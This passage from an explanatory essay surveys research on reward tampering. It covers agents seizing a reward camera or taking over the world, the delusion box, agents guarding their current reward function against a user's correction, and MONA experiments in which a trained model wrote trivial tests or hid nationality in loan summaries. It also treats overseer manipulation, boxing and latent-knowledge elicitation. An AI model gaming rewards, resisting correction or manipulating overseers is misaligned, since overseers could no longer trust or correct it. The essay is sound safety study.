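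The argument about the guards is less convincing if they don't maximise long-term reward. A guard that cares only about the next hour gains little from an offer of permanent reward, and a guard that imitates a human security officer might report the offer. Even a guard with a long horizon would accept only if it believed the stronger agent would keep its promise.

### Why not alter its own memory?

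An agent that can build a comet defence can presumably also edit its own program. One interviewer asked why it wouldn't do the easier thing and edit the program to set its reward to the maximum.

Cohen's answer depends on which proximal hypothesis the agent believes. If it believes that reward equals the number the camera sees, it has no reason to edit its program, because that wouldn't change the number. If it believes that reward equals the value in a memory cell, it has a reason to overwrite the cell. But somebody might notice and shut the computer down the next day, erasing the 1, so the agent would also have to stop people from interfering with the computer. Tampering with the memory makes the first step easier, but the agent still has a reason to come into conflict with people.

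The interviewer also suggested that the agent could delete its memories of low rewards, which would raise its average. Cohen replied that no model of the world consistent with the agent's past data predicts more reward from doing this. The agent chooses actions by the rewards it expects them to bring, and forgetting an old reward of 0.2 doesn't produce a new one. Similarly, the agent wouldn't edit itself to believe the distal hypothesis again, because it would lose the ability to consider a hypothesis that might be true and could miss a great deal of reward.

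### The delusion box

An earlier thought experiment gave agents full control of their inputs and compared what different kinds of agent would do with it. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, placed a device called the delusion box between an agent and the rest of its environment. At each step, the agent sends the box a short program, and the box uses the program to change the observation before it reaches the agent. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau considered four idealised agents modelled on AIXI:

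| Agent | What it tries to maximise | What it does with the box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learner | Total reward | Replaces every reward with a 1 |
| Goal seeker | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, the sooner the better | Shows itself the shortest series of observations that counts as reaching the goal |
| Prediction seeker | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Shows itself something predictable |
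| Knowledge seeker | What it learns about its environment | Does not use the box consistently |

The agents don't know at first that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability a reinforcement learner gives to its existence, and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it expects without using it. The learner's expected reward is at least $P$ if it uses the box and at most $P\bar{r} + (1-P)$ if it doesn't, so it will use the box at the latest when

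$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

With an expected reward of 0.7, it doesn't need to be more than 77% sure. The goal seeker may need much less certainty. If it could reach its goal honestly in ten steps but fake the observations in three, a probability of 1 in 128 is enough.

The knowledge seeker seeks observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can. It can't learn much from a program that it wrote itself, and while it uses the box it learns nothing about the world outside. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explained that an agent can fake reward but not knowledge. This makes the knowledge seeker unusual, but it isn't a way to get an agent to cure patients or pick up litter, because the knowledge seeker pursues those tasks only as far as it can learn from them.

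In this first version, nothing outside can interfere with the box, so the agents lose nothing by using it. Ring and Orseau then put each agent's program into the environment, where other things could change it. In a simple case, the environment can replace the reinforcement learner with a "simpleton" that always sets its own reward to 0. The original agent has already used the box to set its reward to 1, so its reward is 1 exactly when its program is intact. An optimal reinforcement learner therefore behaves just like an agent whose only goal is to survive. It can still see the world, because it needs to overwrite only its reward, whereas the goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace their observations.

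This supports the step from controlling a reward to protecting whatever keeps it high, but it doesn't show that protection takes all available energy. Ring and Orseau mention that an agent in this position might reach safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Cohen's stronger conclusion requires that hiding and negotiating leave more risk than taking control, which is plausible if the agent is sure to win but much less plausible otherwise.

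### Shorter horizons

Cohen and colleagues list myopia, imitation learning, quantilisation and risk aversion among the recent approaches to avoiding this outcome. None of these tells the agent which hypothesis is right. They change how it plans, so that a wrong or unwelcome answer does less harm. (The list also includes inverse reinforcement learning, which changes the goal itself.)

A myopic agent cares only about its next reward, or its next few, so Cohen's fourth assumption, that testing sacrifices little reward, may fail, but only if the agent's horizon is very short. At the odds of 1,024 to 1 in the earlier example, the paper test became worthwhile after about 57 minutes, so an agent that cares about the next hour would still run it. A one-hour horizon protects people mainly because the agent probably can't take over the world in that time.

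Cohen is nervous about finding out how long the agent's horizon can safely be. He also points out that the agent might extend the horizon itself. Suppose it maximises its reward until a timer goes off after an hour, but would need an hour and a half to break the timer. If it can find some way to delay the signal, its real horizon is longer than its designers think. They should therefore consider how long the agent would need to break the timer, rather than how long it would need to take over the world.

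The drawback of a myopic agent is that it won't do work that brings reward only later, such as the can-collecting robot's trip home to recharge. Developers who want an agent to run a company or a research programme therefore have a strong reason to lengthen its horizon. This may be why Cohen and his co-authors suggested in The Conversation that policymakers could ban agents that use extensive computation to plan over the long term in environments that include people.

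### An operator in the room

Cohen's own proposal, the sealed room, makes a limited horizon more useful by adding physical isolation. In the usual AI-in-a-box thought experiment, the AI can still talk to somebody outside, and Cohen finds it convincing that a sufficiently advanced agent could use that person to gain power. In the sealed room, the agent can only display text, and the operator who reads it is locked in too. The episode ends when the operator opens the door, and the agent optimises only rewards from before that moment.

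The operator then leaves and tells other people what they have learned. The agent could have manipulated the operator into doing something outside, but it has no reason to, since nothing outside can affect the rewards it optimises. If sensors detect a possible information leak from the room, the episode ends early. Cohen thinks engineers could probably make such a room secure enough that no agent inside could take over the world, which would make the fifth assumption false.

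An agent that optimises only for rewards in the current episode can still learn from every earlier one, so a short horizon doesn't imply that it is ignorant.

The ambiguity remains inside the room. An agent rewarded for answers that seem true may flatter or mislead the operator into giving high rewards. Cohen called this bad but not a disaster, since the damage is confined to the operator's brain and the designers can adjust the system and try again. That seems a little optimistic, because the operator can still hold false beliefs after leaving the room. The agent has no incentive to plant a false belief in order to cause harm later, but it may have an incentive to plant one that earns a reward now, and a false belief about a drug or a bridge can cause harm even if nobody planned it.

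The agent can also help only by telling the operator things the operator can understand. It can explain how to build something, for example, but can't build it itself. The learning algorithm in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* is intractable, so engineers couldn't run the design, though they might apply its pattern to practical agents.

### Expecting the worst

Cohen's pessimistic agent goes by the worst case among its plausible world-models. Suppose it has three: the distal one, the proximal one, and one in which people turn the agent off if it interferes with the camera. Using the earlier figures, its expected reward per step might be:

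| Model | Leave the camera alone | Take control of the camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward equals the number on the box | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Reward equals the number the camera sees | 0.7 | 1 |
| People turn the agent off if it interferes | 0.7 | 0 |
| Worst case | 0.7 | 0 |

The agent leaves the camera alone and doesn't need to know which model is true. If it were less pessimistic and dismissed the third model as too unlikely, its worst case for taking control would still be 0.5, so it would leave the camera alone. But then a smudge on the lens might convince it that the first model is false, and no remaining model would predict a bad result. So the agent has to be pessimistic enough to keep models that predict bad results from any radically new plan.

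Such an agent would also avoid good new plans, so Cohen gives it a human mentor. When every option looks bad, the agent lets the mentor act, and it sees that the mentor's actions don't lead to disaster. In time it does at least as well as the mentor. Cohen expects it to do better, since only a strange model would predict disaster from a small, sensible improvement, but he isn't sure how much better. This approach to safety takes up the mentor's time, and the agent misses out on whatever it is too cautious to try.

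The theory concerns an idealised agent, but Cohen told Hear This Idea about a practical system called RAMBO, by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes, that works in a similar way. One neural network chooses actions to maximise expected reward. Another models the environment and is trained to minimise that reward while still fitting the fixed set of past data the system learns from. Cohen thought it plausible that a scaled-up version could be both superhuman and safe.

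### Imitation and quantilisation

Cohen's preferred remedy is imitation learning. An imitation learner predicts what a person would do in a situation and then does that. It doesn't choose actions for their reward, so neither hypothesis affects what it does. Cohen argues that this is safe because no human has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that did would be making an obvious mistake about how people behave. Other safety researchers disagree, but their arguments haven't convinced him. The main drawback is that an accurate imitator will perform only about as well as people do, and developers usually want something better.

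Quantilisation, which Cohen credits to Jessica Taylor's paper, is a compromise. A quantiliser imitates how a person behaves when they do unusually well, for example better than they would 90% of the time. If the imitation is exact, the quantiliser never does anything that a person would never do. Its designers can make it more ambitious by having it imitate only the best 1% of behaviour, or the best trillionth.

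The difficulty is that a learned imitation is never exact. In an unfamiliar situation, a sensible predictor gives a small probability to many actions because it can't rule them out. Suppose it gives a one-in-a-million probability to a plan for seizing the camera, which no person would carry out, and this plan would earn more reward than anything else. Conditioning on the best fraction $q$ of behaviour multiplies the plan's probability by $1/q$, up to a maximum of 1:

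| Fraction of behaviour kept | Probability of seizing the camera |
| --- | --- |
| Best 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Best 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Best 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Best 1 in a trillion | 1 |

In the last two rows, the system is just maximising reward. Cohen suggests an imitator whose probabilities need not add up to 1. It would give probability only to actions it is confident a person might take, and would ask for another demonstration with whatever probability is left over. It would therefore need a mentor again some of the time. Somebody would still have to choose how ambitious to be, which is hard without knowing which of a person's rarest actions are dangerous.

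### Approval in place of outcomes

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a form of myopia on an agent that can block a camera. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, comes from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*. An ordinary agent maximises its return, but at step $i$ a MONA agent maximises only

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can therefore do things that pay off later, but only if the overseer can see why they would. The overseer must score the action by prediction, without waiting to see how it turns out.

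The test environment, Camera Dropbox, adapts an idea that Stuart Armstrong published in 2015. An agent moves around a 4-by-4 grid that contains two boxes and has a hole in the bottom left corner. It gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera pointed along the bottom row ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can push a box in front of the camera and then put both boxes in the hole. It then gets 2 instead of 1, minus 0.01 for each extra step. By the designers' standards, the second box is worth −1, so the two boxes together are worth 0.

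Farquhar and colleagues computed the best policy under the reward the designers wanted, and used the value this policy assigns to each situation as the approval score. In some runs they added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. They varied how many steps ahead the agent planned, from 1 up to the full episode. With accurate approval, the agent that planned one step ahead pushed in a single box and didn't learn to block the camera, while agents with longer horizons learned to block it. When the approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise there was some horizon at which it performed strongly without blocking the camera.

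Several variations help explain the result:

- With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it cheated less than an agent with very noisy approval.
- With PPO, a common algorithm for training neural networks, ordinary training led to blocking the camera and MONA led to the intended behaviour, averaged over 10 runs of each.
- A network that started out always blocking the camera unlearned this under MONA. So the method had removed the incentive to cheat, and hadn't merely kept the agent from discovering how.
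- In a version with four translucent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more it needed, the longer its horizon could safely be.

The last result is the experimental counterpart of Cohen's worry about the clock, because the safe horizon depends on how long the quickest form of tampering takes, and designers usually won't know that. A shorter horizon doesn't always make an agent worse at the task. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Nor does it always make the agent safer, since a myopic agent could complete the first half of a trick by chance and then be near enough to finish it.

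The experiment is about planning and doesn't test whether an agent would form the two hypotheses. In the main version, the algorithm works from the known rules of the grid. The accurate approval score comes from the reward the designers intended, so the overseer already knows which moves are good. In the real world, getting that knowledge is much of the difficulty.

Farquhar and colleagues also trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. After ordinary training, it answered a list-sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then writing code that returned the list unchanged. After MONA training, it wrote code that sorted the list. In the other task, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary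 alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The ordinarily trained model exceeded this limit by making its summaries more negative for English applicants without mentioning nationality, while the MONA model stayed at about 0.4.

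The cheating came back when approval depended on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it. The model in training learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, which swayed the copy. So an overseer who checks outcomes gives the agent a reason to influence them, even though checking them is normally a sensible precaution.

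MONA should outperform imitation. If the approval score is the value that an expert's policy would go on to achieve, an agent that optimises it perfectly gets at least as much reward as the expert from every situation. But an agent trained this way would probably not have found move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that at first looked like a blunder to top players, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems because they think the risks are too limited to justify this loss in performance. Their follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, points out that training chatbots on people's ratings already resembles MONA in one respect, since people typically rate one response at a time.

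The method also does not prevent single-step cheating. A MONA agent has no incentive to influence later rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval score for its current action, for example by making a human rater believe the action will turn out well. The ambiguity about reward therefore applies to the approval score too.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a later preprint, reproduced the original contrast from the public code and then replaced the ideal overseer with other sources of approval, including noisy ones, deliberately wrong ones and a classifier trained to predict outcomes. In small pilot runs, the best learned overseer produced no observed cheating, but the agent did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under an ideal overseer. The preprint attributes the gap to too little optimisation. The absence of cheating is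 therefore weak evidence for the learned overseer, since an agent that rarely gets even one box into the hole has had little chance to cheat.

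## Giving an agent goals about the world

An agent with a short horizon or a pessimistic outlook still maximises the reward signal it receives, but it does not go as far to increase it. Designers could instead have the agent score the states of the world it predicts, and use its sensors only to find out which state the world is in, as a nurse uses a thermometer to check a patient. Someone would then have to specify which states the agent should aim for.

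### Scoring the box and not the camera

After a history $h_t$, an ordinary reinforcement learner picks the policy $\pi$ with the highest

$$V_{\text{signal}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} r_i \;\Big|\; h_t, \pi\right]$$

where $r_i$ is the reward signal at step $i$ and $m$ is the last step the agent cares about. An agent with a goal about the world picks the policy with the highest

$$V_{\text{world}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} u(s_i) \;\Big|\; h_t, \pi\right]$$

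where $s_i$ is the state of the world at step $i$ and $u$ is a *utility function*, which gives each state a score. Both agents can use the same world-model to make their predictions.

For the magic box, let $u(s_i)$ be the number on the display. Suppose the display reads 0.62 and the agent is deciding whether to hold a sheet with a 1 on it in front of the camera for ten steps:

| Plan | Predicted total of the reward signal | Predicted total of the number on the box |
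| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the camera alone | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Cover the camera | 10 | 6.2 at most |

The first agent goes by the middle column, so it covers the camera. The second goes by the last column, where covering the camera gains nothing and may even lose something, because the agent can't see how its work affects the box while the paper is up.

Hibbard (2011) proposed this design in *Model-based Utility Functions* as an answer to Ring and Orseau's delusion box. He thought people already work in a similar way. For example, his dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but he was confident they were resting in the kitchen, so he judged them reasonably happy. Since he wanted them to be well, he had a reason to avoid anything that would give him a false picture of their condition. Watching a film wouldn't mislead him, because he knew that films are make-believe.

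Hibbard's agent first learns the single most probable program $q$ that explains its history $h$. It then computes

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

where each $z$ is one way the model's internal states might have gone. If the agent is 90% sure that the box shows 0.62 and 10% sure that it shows 0.5, the utility is 0.608. A picture of a 1 that the agent put in front of the camera itself doesn't change either probability.

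In one of Hibbard's examples, a variable in the environment keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the variable, and it can replace its observations with any others. An agent that keeps observing the variable is right on three of every four steps and has to guess on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it feeds itself false observations, it has to guess on every step and averages 0.5.

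The agent gains from watching because its environment is random. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so it would have no reason to cover the camera or to keep it clear. He also proves that the agent won't rewrite its own utility function if nothing else can alter its program and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. This is because it would judge any rewrite by its current utility function. He supports his main claim, that such agents don't delude themselves, with examples rather than a general proof.

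A utility function over states of the world can still depend on what the camera sees, because that is part of the state of the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates the inner state from the distortion that the agent applies to its own inputs. An agent whose utility depends only on the inner state has no incentive to distort its inputs. But a utility function can also give each state the reward the agent would perceive there, and this function reaches its maximum when the distortion fixes the reward at 1. The function $u(s) = b$, where $b$ is the number on the box, is of the first kind, and $u(s) = c$, where $c$ is the number the camera sees, is of the second, so the designers have to program the agent with $u(s) = b$.

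### Two kinds of tampering

In practice, a program called the *implemented reward function* usually does the scoring, using whatever information about the world reaches it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways an agent could corrupt the score. It could tamper with the reward function, for example by sending itself a fake manufacturer's update that sets every score to the maximum. Or it could tamper with the function's inputs, like a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. The sheet of paper is an example of input tampering.

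To find out which designs give an agent a reason to tamper, Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams*. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show what affects what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. The diagram for an ordinary reinforcement learner contains these two paths:

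$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

On the first path, the agent's action $A_1$ changes the state of the world $S_2$, which affects the reward $R_2$. This is how the designers want the agent to earn reward. On the second path, the action changes $\Theta_2$, the reward function used at the next step.

If no path in a diagram runs from the agent's decisions through a variable to the agent's rewards, the agent has no reason to influence that variable. If there is such a path, the agent may have a reason to, but the diagram can't establish that it does. When a variable affects rewards only through the agent's later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence it is to make it more informative.

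### Keeping the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with the reward function in a small grid, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the area})$$

The designers want diamonds, but the program starts out rewarding rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user sets $\theta_{\text{diamond}}$ to 1 and $\theta_{\text{rock}}$ to −1. The agent can also step on squares that switch each number between −1 and 1. An ordinary learner that plays optimally sets both numbers to 1 and then collects everything.

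Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested a remedy for programs that can rewrite themselves, which is to score every predicted future with the reward function the agent has now. At step $k$, the agent replaces the first of these sums with the second:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

Setting both numbers to 1 next week no longer makes a plan look better today. But next week the agent will choose its actions using that week's reward function, and its behaviour depends on whether it plans for this.

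If an agent takes into account that its reward function might change, it will want to keep its present one so that it goes on pursuing the same thing later. This protects the function from accidents, but in the grid the agent avoids the user as well as the switches, so it misses the user's correction and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if it will always have its present function doesn't avoid the user, so people can correct it. In the grid, it receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

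Both designs need the reward function to affect the world only through the agent's actions. This could fail if other people can inspect the program, because the agent might then change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate. Both also need the reward function to score states of the world, not later versions of itself. The agent that plans for changes also needs a reward function that carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction.

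### Scoring a history or a belief

In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. The agent can visit a square that adds a fake diamond to its view, as if it had taped a small picture to its lens. It gets the most reward by filling all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. Keeping the present reward function doesn't prevent this, because only the function's input is false.

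One solution is a reward function that scores the whole record of actions and observations. The record includes any visits to the square with the fake diamonds, so the function can withhold reward afterwards. Everitt and colleagues point out that such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the job, because it could reward the agent only for following that policy exactly. In the grid, that policy is to take one step up, walk right and stop. But designers who knew the right policy could program it directly. A useful function would have to recognise that the job was done, however the agent did it, using a record that the agent can influence.

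The other solution develops Hibbard's idea. A model-based agent can summarize what it has learned in a *belief state* $B_t$, such as a list of probabilities for the states the world might be in. The reward is then $R(B_t; \Theta)$, and the observations are used only to keep the beliefs accurate. If a sheet of paper covered the camera, the agent would still believe that the box shows 0.62, and the program would score that belief.

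This makes the reward depend on how the agent represents its beliefs. Suppose one model represents "90% sure of state 1, 10% sure of state 2" as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A program that reads the first number as the probability of state 1 would now encourage the opposite behaviour, although the world has not changed. As with the reward function, the designers can have the agent plan as if its model will never change, which removes its incentive to tamper with the model.

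Everitt and colleagues accept that the method prevents input tampering only if the reward function reads the agent's beliefs correctly. If it misreads some unusual belief state, the agent can earn a high score by getting into that state. The beliefs must also contain the relevant fact. Tracking the box helps a model learn to predict observations only if some possible observation would reveal what the box shows. The example with the paper meets this condition, since the agent could take the paper down and look.

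Everitt and colleagues also consider isolating or encrypting the reward process, but doubt that these defences would hold against an increasingly capable agent. This is a good reason to prefer designs that remove the incentive to tamper with it, and their analysis explains unusually clearly the conditions for doing so. They acknowledge that it doesn't supply a good reward function.

### Treating reward and behaviour as evidence

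If nobody can write the right utility function, an agent might learn it. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions, with a probability for each that depends on what has happened so far. Such an agent picks the policy with the highest

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

where each $h$ is a complete history and each $U$ is a utility function from the pool. A reward of 1 now counts as evidence about the right $U$, and the agent gains nothing from the number as such.

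It may still gain from influencing the evidence, since $P(U \mid h)$ depends on a history that the agent helps to make. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, set out conditions under which agents have this motive, along with an "indifferent" agent that lacks it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls learning processes of this kind "riggable", and shows that an agent may do worse by every goal it considers possible in order to end up with an easy one. Suppose a household robot doesn't know whether its owner cares about a tidy house or a good dinner:

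| Plan | Score for tidiness | Score for dinner | What the robot will learn | Value by the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask an open question | 0.8 | 0.3 | Tidiness or dinner, with equal probability | 0.55 |
| Talk the owner into saying "tidiness" | 0.7 | 0.2 | Tidiness, for certain | 0.7 |

The second plan leaves the house less tidy and the dinner worse, but the formula gives it the higher value.

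The robot would behave better if it treated the owner's goal as a fixed fact that its actions can't change. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. There is one intended reward function $\Theta_*$, which the agent never sees, and the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i} R(S_i; \Theta_*) \;\Big|\; \text{the data so far and the data to come}\right]$$

Talking the owner into saying "tidiness" wouldn't make tidiness any more valuable, and it would ruin the owner's answer as evidence. Under conditions like those for the earlier designs, the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make it more informative. That incentive could still lead to harm, for instance if the agent interrogated people by force to learn what they want.

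The best-known methods of this sort belong to *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. In a cooperative version that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a person and an agent both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The agent needs a model of how people's goals lead to their choices. In a common model, the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to $e^{v}$, where $v$ is the option's value to that person.

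Suppose Alice can have vegetables or ice cream. If vegetables are worth one unit more to her, the model gives a 73% chance that she will take them, and if ice cream is worth one unit more, a 27% chance. Each time she takes vegetables, the odds that she prefers them go up by a factor of about 2.7, or about 20 after three such dinners.

*Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies similar reasoning to the designers. The agent assumes that they chose their reward function because it led to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind, and that it may be wrong elsewhere. If they wrote "reward equals the number the camera sees" for a setting in which nothing could interfere with the camera, this would have made sense whether they wanted a high number on the box or in the camera's image, so the agent remains unsure which they wanted. Hadfield-Menell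 and colleagues combined the method with risk-averse planning, which would lead the agent to leave the camera alone as long as it took seriously the possibility that the designers wanted a high number on the box.

Cohen's objection to other kinds of evidence applies here too. In the abstract of the 2022 paper, he and his colleagues mention a similar failure in approximate solutions to assistance games, which include cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Alice's behaviour also reaches the agent through a channel, such as a video recording. The agent may conclude that she wants vegetables, or that a certain kind of recording satisfies her. The second conclusion would give it a reason to take control of the recording.

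The probability of the second idea again depends on the agent's prior, as does the agent's model of how goals lead to data. Everitt and colleagues explain that the designers have to specify this model because the agent never observes $\Theta_*$. The usual model of choice doesn't describe data that the agent has tampered with, because such data need not look like the choices of a person pursuing a goal. The 2017 theorem on corrupted rewards also showed that the agent needed an assumption that its data couldn't supply.

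One design avoids having to specify this connection. The agent predicts what reward function its users would eventually have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and maximises that function. In the first grid, the harmless policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have chosen diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. It gains nothing by manipulating the real user, because this can't change what the user would have chosen under the harmless policy. For the same reason, it may ignore a genuine correction that the user wouldn't have made under that policy.

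### What people want for its own sake

Suppose Alice dislikes vegetables but eats them for her health. An assistant that has watched her choose them twenty times might wrongly conclude that she enjoys them, and cook more of them instead of looking for a healthier ice cream. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that common reward-learning methods make this mistake, and that even a small degree of it can be disastrous.

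The *reward* of a state is how good the state is in itself, while its *value* also counts what a person expects to follow. One standard method learns a reward from people's choices between two short clips of behaviour, on the assumption that they prefer the clip containing more reward. But people also consider where each clip ends. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. A person might choose a clip that ends near the top of the ladder over one that ends on the floor because it leaves the player closer to the key. The algorithm then assigns reward to being on the ladder. In a 2018 experiment, an agent with a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

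Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward can equal the value function plus a constant. This happens when people compare single steps from the same starting point, judge each step by its reward plus the value of the state it leads to, and provide unlimited data that connects all the states.

To show what follows, they use an environment with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0 and which it leaves with a small probability $\varepsilon$ per step when it tries to. It then passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1 to reach the goal, which is worth $M$, and afterwards it returns to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state for as long as it likes. Take $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 1/100$, and suppose the learned reward is right everywhere except in the intermediate state, where it is 5 instead of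 −1:

| Policy | Average true reward per step | Average learned reward per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep going through to the goal | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward stays in the intermediate state forever, which is the worst thing it could do. More generally, suppose the learned reward is a mixture

$$\hat{r} = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta V_*$$

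of the true reward $r$ and the value $V_*$. However small $\beta$ is, as long as it stays above some fixed positive number, the same failure occurs once $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough.

The theorem covers only this environment, but Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever the agent can't often revisit the best states and can easily stay in states that lead to them. They imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A system that had learned to treat the first minute as good in itself might keep assigning one-minute exercises indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop coming. A provider could correct this once somebody noticed, but the system might then settle on another intermediate step.

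*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) attributes the problem to how these methods represent people. A reward function can express that someone values an outcome but not why, so it can't separate what they want from what they believe will bring it about.

The confusion of means and ends resembles the one between the box and the camera, since Alice's choices fit several links in the chain from her plate to her health. It should be easier to resolve, though, because if someone offered Alice an ice cream that she knew was as healthy as the vegetables, she would choose differently depending on whether she values vegetables for themselves or for her health. The hard part is building a learner that keeps both explanations open until it sees such a choice.

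### Finding the box inside the model

Even designers who know exactly what they want have to express it in terms of the agent's world-model. They can write $u(s) = b$ only if they can identify the part of the model that stands for the number on the box. This is simple for chess, because they write the model themselves. For the physical world, Hibbard suggested writing specifications in advance as text, pictures or recordings. Once the agent had learned its model, an algorithm would match these specifications to structures in it. His example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise.

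Hibbard assumes the matching algorithm exists and doesn't describe how it would work. In one of his toy environments, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", and it succeeds because the learned model contains exactly one such variable. He acknowledges that a specification might match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. He also acknowledges that the match may change as the agent learns. He still expects human designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work.

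In a 2020 post on what he called the *pointers problem*, John Wentworth gave reasons to be less confident. People value things as they appear in their own model of the world, such as a friend's happiness or the health of a forest. A more accurate model might divide the world up differently and have no single variable for either. Some things people care about may not exist. Someone might want a grandparent's ghost to be at peace, but an agent won't find the ghost however accurate its model is. Designers therefore need a way to match a concept in a person's model to whatever corresponds to it in the agent's, if anything does. In the extreme case, as noted earlier, the agent's model might contain nothing a person would recognise.

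Suppose the model does represent the box. The designers could try to find the variable for the number on the box by showing the model labelled photographs and looking for a part of the model whose value always matches the label. In ordinary photographs, the number on the box and the number in the image are the same, so the labels fit the variables for both equally well. The designers then can't tell from the labels which variable is the right one, which is the same problem the agent had.

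The designers can add photographs in which a sheet of paper covers the box and label them with the number behind the paper. This rules out the number in the image as a candidate. But the designers can only label cases in which they know what the box shows, so they can't rule out what a well-informed person would believe the box shows.

The 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, is about this difficulty. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, has learned to forecast what the vault's cameras will show after any series of actions. If a thief took the diamond and put a screen showing it in front of the cameras, the predictor might represent the theft internally while forecasting a normal image. The designers train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond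 still there?" from the predictor's internal states.

They train it on cases in which people can tell the right answer. At least two reporters would do perfectly on these:

- The *direct translator* finds what the predictor has represented about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after looking at the camera images, and gives that as its answer.

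If the thief uses the screen, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. People who see only the images would mark the direct translator's answer wrong, so training on their judgement in such cases would make things worse by favouring the human simulator.

As with the distal and proximal hypotheses, the outcome depends on which reporter the training process favours before it sees any data. One option is to favour the simpler reporter. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe how a person reads the images and 200 bits to translate the internal states of a small predictor, the direct translator is simpler. But a larger predictor might represent the vault in terms so unfamiliar that the translation takes 5,000 bits, while simulating the person still takes 1,000. The human simulator would then be simpler. The Alignment Research Center looked for a strategy that would work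 even in the worst case, but found a counterexample to each one it considered in the report.

A more modest aim is to detect when a set of measurements is false. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provided four text datasets for testing whether language models can help with this. Each example includes several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. Like the cameras in the vault example, the measurements can all indicate that the outcome occurred when it didn't. A detection method starts with a model that already predicts the measurements well, and must distinguish examples where the outcome was real from those where something tampered with the measurements.

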